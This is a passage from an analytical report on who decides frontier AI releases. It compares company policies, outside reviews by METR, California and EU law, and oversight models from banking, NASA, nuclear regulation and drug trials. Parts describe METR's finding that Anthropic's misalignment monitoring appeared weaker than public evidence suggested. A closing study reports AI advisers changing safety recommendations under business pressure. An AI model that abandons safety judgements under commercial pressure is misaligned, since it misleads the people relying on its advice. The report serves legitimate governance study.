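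If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, the company promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

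Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it clarified that wording in April.

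Critics were not persuaded. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

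Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But the old commitment also protected executives who wanted to delay a release, because they could point to a written rule. OpenAI's executives had that protection when they slowed Astra. Anthropic will most likely be neither far ahead of its competitors nor surrounded by careful ones. In that position, an executive who wants to wait must argue for it on the merits, against colleagues who can always reply that somebody else will go ahead.

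Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is a safeguard against overusing that argument. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even as it proceeds. But the executives who write the argument can influence whether it triggers the rule. They could avoid the extra approval by claiming that their own model's risk is low, so the rule gives them an incentive to offer that reason even when it isn't the real one.

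OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, with a different check on its use. The company may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. For executives who fear blame, having to explain themselves in public may be a stronger deterrent than having to convince the board and trustees, as Anthropic's executives must.

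### Four companies compared

METR's overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists internal and external accountability among the common features of companies' policies, but the amount of detail varies widely. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and named three internal councils as examples. In September 2025, a revision extended reviews to some large internal deployments. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to accept a recommendation to deploy. Both companies pay their own internal reviewers.

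| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety argument | Staff who assess the model |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate" internal body | Executive officers or delegates |
| Who can overrule | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | No stated power to reverse; board and Trust must approve if competitors' risks are a major reason | Not specified | General board oversight |
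| Who appoints the reviewers | Company leaders | Not specified for the officer; the Trust approves outside reviewers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Is dissent recorded? | The group's reasons, but not necessarily minority views | Internal criticism goes to the board and Trust | Not specified | Not specified |
| Are exceptions published? | Yes, if a competitor's conduct is the reason | Yes, usually in the next Risk Report | Not specified | Not specified |

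If several councils could count as appropriate under Google's wording, a project's sponsor might choose the friendliest, while a rival might insist on the slowest. After an accident, each council could say that the matter had belonged to another, as General Motors' committees did with the ignition switch. Microsoft's executive officers are easier to hold responsible, unless they have delegated the decision. Both companies may have much more precise rules that they don't publish, so the gaps in the table may not exist in their internal rules.

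### What outside reviewers may see and publish

An outside reviewer isn't competing for anyone's job at the company, so she lacks the most obvious reason an employee might have to obstruct a colleague, but she can see only what the company allows her to see.

METR has tested several versions of this arrangement. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic was planning to change the public report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. Readers could therefore see what had changed during the discussions, which they rarely can when a company quietly corrects a draft.

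In October, METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method, but Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", though. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

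Private access therefore left the reviewers with a less favorable view, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting them publish it. But a veto over publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know about it may soften their wording in advance. Outsiders also can't tell how many reviews a company has suppressed.

The terms improved the next month. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.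 The review assessed the models as they stood on 15 July but came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, so it could inform later decisions but couldn't have stopped anyone from using those models in the meantime.

Anthropic promises in its policy to give formal reviewers more freedom than it gave METR in October. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The company has to commission such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic judges whether a model is highly capable, so its executives could avoid the duty by interpreting ambiguous evidence to mean that it isn't. But since April the Trust has been able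 to request a review whenever it wants, and the company must get its approval for the choice of reviewer.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Within days, a letter supported by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions that the companies should meet, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026).

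Evaluators with that kind of access could learn things that no report would contain. They might hear that a team had dropped a test to meet a deadline, or notice that a worried engineer had stopped coming to meetings. They could also compare what an executive told the board with what his staff told the evaluators. Such access would make insincere approval and sabotage harder to conceal.

OpenAI's first version appears to be narrower. On 16 November, the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Protocols cover the scope of each project, a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't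 be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot didn't meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had said in September.

Some limits on evaluators' access are reasonable, since evaluators with access to every system would be a security risk. But agreeing on a scope also lets internal politics affect the evaluation, because the company helps decide which questions the evaluators ask. An executive who knows where the problem is can steer them away from it by offering an interesting project in another area.

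*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would not be one even with full access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of them. This closeness is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to using its work as a source of information, because the October review contained criticism that a friend of the company might have preferred to leave out.

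Executives can also cite an outside review to defend themselves after an accident. They could truthfully say that METR had agreed the risk was low, and leave out its view that the report couldn't rule out the danger. Reviewers can protect themselves by publishing their reasons, as METR did. Selective quotation is a greater risk with private reviews, which Anthropic's policy also permits, because the public would have only the company's summary.

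### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary rules into obligations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, notify the state of serious safety incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require developers to get permission for a launch or specify who inside the company must approve it.

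Making a company follow its own rules may also encourage it to write modest ones. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law, while its separate *Preparedness Framework* describes practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise meets legal requirements through documents separate from its scaling policy. This separation is reasonable because the laws define risks differently from the companies' own policies. But a promise to pause may be harder to enforce if it appears only in the voluntary document, and an executive deciding whether to break it would have less to fear from the attorney general.

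The act's whistleblower protections bear more directly on internal politics. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may not share it with that person.

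These provisions give a reviewer a way around an executive who wants approval without a real review, but they leave out many people and situations. A product engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may not count as responsible for managing such risks, although California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reports a crime or another legal violation. Neither an outside evaluator such as METR nor a journalist is on the list of recipients. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. If that was the reason, this law would have helped him only if he had also raised the danger with someone on the list. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he could be expected to hold that view, but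 the law has this gap whether or not OpenAI treated the three fairly.

The European Union addresses more of these issues. Its code of practice, which divides responsibility for risk, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models who break the act. Signatories also agree to give staff who assess risk enough independence to be unbiased, and not to punish workers who report dangers to the authorities. They must get qualified outsiders to test a risky model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

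It is hard to tell from OpenAI's public account whether such an allocation works. A subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides the company's models in Europe, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. For who decides on a deployment, the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the parent company's chief executive or a designee decides. The Irish directors could thus be answerable for a launch that someone in San Francisco approved. OpenAI publishes only a summary of what it prepares under the code, so the full version may give the directors stronger powers or name the executives who own and monitor each risk.

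In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described it in early December as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. A federal regulator could block dangerous models, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company couldn't dismiss these evaluators for writing an unwelcome report, which answers Gyges's main objection to METR. But after an accident, executives could blame the government because its evaluators had been present. Liability would counteract that, because the developer would still have to pay. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, companies' own rules would govern most American releases until mid-2028.

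## Which decision structures have been shown to resist pressure

Companies can make politics less rewarding in their release decisions without waiting for a law. Banks, NASA, nuclear regulators and drug companies have long tried to protect reviewers from people who want a particular answer. None of the evidence on their methods comes from AI releases, and some of it is discouraging.

### Risk officers in banks

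An independent reporting line should protect reviewers from pressure by executives who would otherwise control their pay and promotion. Banks have a similar problem. A trader can collect a bonus on a bet long before it fails, and a risk officer who depends on the trader's boss would find it hard to object.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) measured the strength of risk management at 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, using an index of six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

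Ellul and Yerramilli compared this index with how far each bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in the following year. The typical fall was 4.7%, compared with about 4.4% at banks one standard deviation higher on the index. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the same improvement in the index was associated with a fall of about 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk management before the 2007–08 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

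This doesn't prove that risk officers restrained anyone, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for that explanation. Banks whose shares had the worst days in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis hit, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower risk in several statistical tests designed to isolate its effect, but Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations were probably partly true and very hard to separate.

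The index also doesn't record whom the risk officer reported to, so it is better evidence for raising a reviewer's status than for changing whom the reviewer reports to.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stronger test by requiring listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found no evidence that the committees or the risk officers reduced risk, and weak evidence that the risk officers increased it. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank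 risk* (2024), reached the same overall conclusion.

Both results can be right, because a bank that wants to be restrained will give its risk officer rank, money and information, while one that only wants to satisfy the law can appoint someone with little power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see whether a bank had a risk officer, but not whether that person actually reported to the committee. If AI companies behave like these banks, a law that merely requires a head of safety may achieve little.

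Appointing a risk officer might even encourage risk-taking. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Dobbin, Pernell and Jung asked why banks bought more new and untested derivatives after appointing risk officers. They suggested that the officers arrived wanting to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell also thought that other managers policed themselves less because they assumed someone else was managing the risk. Engineers at an AI company could become less careful in the same way once it has a large safety team.

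People can also get round a risk officer by changing how they measure risk. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades run from London. Earlier that year, the bank had adopted a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of those trades. An earlier version of Ellul and Yerramilli's paper (2010) cites the economist René Stulz's warning that risk management easily gets drawn into company politics once it moves away from established quantitative models. AI companies have far fewer established models than banks do, so their safety heads probably have to win more arguments about how to measure risk.

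### NASA's independent engineers

NASA separated its technical reviewers from its project managers after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that the agency did not work that way in practice.

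The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived the launch restriction on Challenger's boosters by himself. Independent engineers might still have granted the same waivers if their own standards had slipped.

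The new arrangement faced an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely that July. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew who disagreed and why. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the next year, so his objection evidently didn't end his career. A public promotion like this probably reassures other engineers more than a written policy would, though one case can't show that dissent is generally safe.

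The dispute over Starliner's crew is the best recent evidence that independent engineers can help stop a risky decision, since technical authorities were among the doubters. But according to The Space Review, NASA's administrator said the most troubling failure the inquiry revealed was in decision making and leadership, not hardware. More than twenty years after Columbia, engineers had the independence to object, but this had not made their leaders want to listen.

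The arrangement can also weaken over time. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues used a computer model of NASA's safety culture to analyse the risks of the new authority. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) reports that the authority stayed effective in about three-quarters of the simulations. In the rest, it improved quickly and then collapsed. The proportions depend on the modellers' assumptions, but the danger is plausible because, after several quiet years, managers see less need for strong reviewers and ambitious engineers prefer to work on projects.

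### Auditors

Many banks divide risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who take risks manage them, a separate risk department monitors and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works and report to the board. Jonas Schuett proposed the model for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), and the European code of practice divides responsibility in a similar way.

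*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that these companies don't seem to follow best practice in managing risk, and that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing. An audit would be most useful against false assurances and sign-offs given as a formality. An auditor who routinely compared claimed approvals with the records should have found the discrepancy over GPT-4's enhancements without anyone having to suspect Altman. Unlike accident investigators, auditors can also examine launches that went well.

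Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should conduct audits. Employees are easier to trust with secrets than an outside firm, but they have more to fear from the people they audit. A yearly audit is cheap but could miss several models, while an audit of every release might become another requirement that product teams learn to meet with paperwork.

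The model's record in banking is poor. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It had blurred responsibilities, the commission found, and risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The commission was judging banks that had failed or misbehaved, so its findings don't show that those banks would have done better without auditors. But the findings agree with the American evidence that the status of such staff matters more than having a department.

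Career concerns can also affect what auditors report. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* cites research on the "impression management techniques" that heads of internal audit use when they report to the board's audit committee. An auditor who wants to seem effective may prefer to report faults that managers can easily fix, such as missing signatures, rather than evidence that the chief executive ignores reviewers. The board could reduce this temptation by choosing the questions for some audits itself.

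### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with the agency on a technical matter. The procedure is meant to stop managers from suppressing objections and to give employees an option besides staying silent or going to the press. A panel of three colleagues, including one from a list the employee supplies, reviews the opinion. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal and ask the agency to publish the file. Under a separate procedure, employees can refuse to sign a document and attach their reasons for the final decision-maker to see.

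The best-known case concerns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector there, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014. Unlike Boisjoly, Peck got a written answer from people who had examined his argument. But the process took more than a year. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous, so a procedure this slow could only have affected a later model.

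Employees file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year, perhaps because most disagreements end earlier or because people are afraid. In 2016 seven of the agency's engineers petitioned it as members of the public to fix an electrical fault in reactors, evidently thinking outside attention would help. The procedure forbids retaliation, but in a 2018 internal study some employees who had raised differing views said they believed doing so had harmed their performance ratings or prospects. Such reports are hard to verify, because people who lose an argument may mistake an ordinary bad rating for retaliation, and a resentful manager can easily hide retaliation in a performance rating. Comparing the later promotions of people who filed opinions with those of similar colleagues would be more informative than asking either group.

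An AI company could easily copy the right to refuse to sign and attach reasons. This would protect sincere dissent, which produced better ideas than assigned dissent in Nemeth and colleagues' experiment. Rivals within the company could also use it, but they would have to put a technical argument in writing for a panel to check. The panel would have to answer within days to affect a launch.

### Committees that can stop a trial

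In a large clinical trial, the company testing a drug and the doctors running the trial usually want the drug to succeed, so many trials have an independent data monitoring committee. While the trial is under way, only the committee and the statisticians who support it see how patients on the drug are doing compared with the others. The committee recommends stopping the trial if the drug proves harmful, clearly works, or has little chance of working. The researchers usually write down in advance how strong the evidence for stopping must be, so nobody can raise the standard after seeing unwelcome results.

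In 1989 such a committee recommended stopping two drugs in an American trial of treatments for irregular heartbeat. Doctors widely prescribed both to heart attack survivors because the drugs made their heartbeats more regular. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. In December 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, a heart drug it had spent about $800 million on, after its committee reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Two days earlier, Pfizer's chief executive had praised the drug to investors.

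These cases show that a committee can overturn both a profession's settled belief and a chief executive's public commitment, but they are famous successes, so we can't infer from them how often committees resist pressure. Most committees formally only advise, but a company that ignored a warning about deaths would have to justify itself to regulators and hospitals.

A committee can still fail if the company chooses members who depend on it. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee monitoring a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx let the trial continue in 1999, although patients on Vioxx were having more heart problems than those on another painkiller. The committee chair's family owned Merck shares. The members may have believed Merck's explanation that the other drug was protecting patients' hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

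The closest equivalent for AI is a gradual release. An outside committee could watch reports of harm as a model goes to 1% of users, then 10%, and stop the expansion under rules written beforehand. It might have caught the flattering GPT-4o update if those rules had covered flattery. But clinical trials have control groups and count deaths, while people can dispute whether a chatbot caused a bad decision. The committee also couldn't stop a release until some harm had occurred, so this method doesn't suit a model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. For those models, the committee would have to rely on test results from before the release, which are much less certain evidence.

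### Betting on the outcome

Employees who tell their boss what he already believes might be more honest if they could make money by being right. In an internal prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract pays $1 if a product launches by June, a price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance that it will. Employees who know the project is late can profit from that knowledge without having to say so in a meeting.

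*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studies prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower. This is good evidence that employees know things that official forecasts leave out, although it doesn't show whether managers made better decisions as a result.

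Google's prediction markets overestimated the chances of outcomes that were good for Google. In an earlier paper with Justin Wolfers, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that new employees were especially optimistic, and that the bias grew on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat near each other also traded alike. Private betting therefore doesn't fully remove enthusiasm or copying. The bias shrank as traders gained experience, but a market on a new kind of danger would have few experienced traders.

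Prediction markets suit questions that come up often and resolve soon, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. They work badly for rare disasters. A market on how much harm a model would do after release never settles if the company cancels the release, so a trader who foresaw the danger might earn nothing. A trader who had bet on an accident would also profit from keeping quiet about a flaw. An executive who dislikes a price can trade against it or close the market.

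### Names on the record or names withheld

Anonymous forecasts encourage candour but leave nobody answerable. If nobody's position is ever known, a safety head can approve a dangerous launch to please her boss and later claim that she opposed it. Attaching names to positions solves that problem, but showing the board who supported a launch may give ambitious people a reason to support it. Visible help has a similar effect in Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model.

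A company might avoid this by separately recording what each person did, what they thought of the risk, and what the company decided, instead of using one signature to represent all three.

| Record | What the board sees before the launch | When it sees the names |
|---|---|---|
| Tests people ran, faults they reported and staff they lent | Everything | Immediately |
| Each reviewer's written estimate of the risk, with reasons | The estimates and reasons | On a fixed later date |
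| The decision to launch, delay or cancel | Everything | Immediately |

Suppose three reviewers each write down the chance of a serious failure before they discuss the model, so none can copy the others. They estimate 2%, 3% and 25%. In an ordinary meeting, the third reviewer might have given way, and the board would have received a unanimous recommendation. With separate estimates, the board sees the 25% and the reasons for it, and can ask for more tests. The reviewers also know from the start that they will have to explain their reasoning. Lerner and Tetlock found that this is one of the conditions under which accountability improves thinking.

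The reviewers' names should stay sealed until after the next important promotion, but not for so long that most of the reviewers have left. Suppose the company launches the model in January 2027 and the board will choose a new chief executive in March 2028. If the names are unsealed after twelve months, a finance director who wants the job knows that the board will learn of his support for the launch just before it chooses. If they are unsealed after eighteen months, the board will already have chosen, so his support can't help him get the job.

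Sealing the names doesn't remove every reason to lie. A rival who knows of a flaw and expects to replace the chief executive after a failure can still write a low estimate of the risk, let her launch, and have her job before anyone learns the estimate was his. Unsealing the names later deters him only if the board is willing to act against someone it has just promoted, perhaps by cancelling his deferred pay.

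The delay lets the company compare estimates with what happened, but this works poorly for rare events. A common scoring method penalises the square of the gap between the estimate, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the safety head reports 4% when she believes 8%, her average penalty rises only from 0.0736 to 0.0752. She would have to make about 740 such forecasts before the difference could be clearly distinguished from luck. If she reported 20% when she believed 40%, about 100 would be enough. Reviewers should therefore also forecast more common events, such as whether users will find a way round a safeguard in the first month.

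Sealed estimates also have practical problems. On a committee of three, everyone may guess who wrote 25%. The chief executive could ask to see reviewers' estimates before they submit them, so the company would have to forbid reviewers from showing them, as secret-ballot rules forbid voters from proving how they voted. Courts could demand the sealed papers after an accident, and lawyers might advise reviewers to write as little as possible, as some General Motors staff believed they should at safety meetings. The arrangement is untested, but a company could try it cheaply by collecting sealed estimates for some launches and unsealed ones for others, then checking whether the sealed estimates varied more and predicted faults better.

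### Asking an AI model to decide

A company might instead give disputed judgements to an AI model, which isn't seeking promotion. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how easily business pressure changes such advice. In one of 20 scenarios, contamination at a food producer was within the legal limit but rising. The model had to recommend continuing production or halting it until the company found the source. Park then added that shareholders expected returns, that the company faced bankruptcy, or that competitors were gaining ground.

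Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its usual recommendation in only 1 of 60 combinations of scenario and pressure, and GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60. Neither changed it in the scenarios about physical safety or honesty. Few of the managers in this report resisted pressure as consistently. Both models are small and their developers have since released better ones, so current models may behave differently.

That firmness came largely from training. Park also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one before and one after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and its developer's values. Pressure reversed 20 of the untrained version's 30 cautious recommendations and 5 of the trained version's 57. When asked to rank groups affected by a business decision, the untrained version put shareholders first 69% of the time, while the trained version did so 28% of the time and more often favoured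 customers.

Park worries that organisations that buy these models inherit values they can't change, because the developer controls the training and the buyer controls only the instructions and questions. An AI company that used its own model would control all three. Executives who wanted easier launches could then argue for training the adviser to be less cautious and describe this, perhaps accurately, as correcting a tendency to refuse too much. Using a competitor's model would prevent that, but the company would have to show a rival the test results for an unreleased system.

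Less powerful people could also influence the model's answer. Whoever prepares the file can leave out a worrying test, and the person asking the question can repeat it until the model recommends launching. If the model recommends launching one time in five, running it five times gives a 67% chance of at least one recommendation to launch. The company could fix the question in advance and log every run, but people would then compete to influence the wording.

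An AI model would be safer with a narrower task, such as listing every claim in a safety report that the test records don't support. Reviewers could check each item, and an executive who wanted to ignore one would have to explain why.
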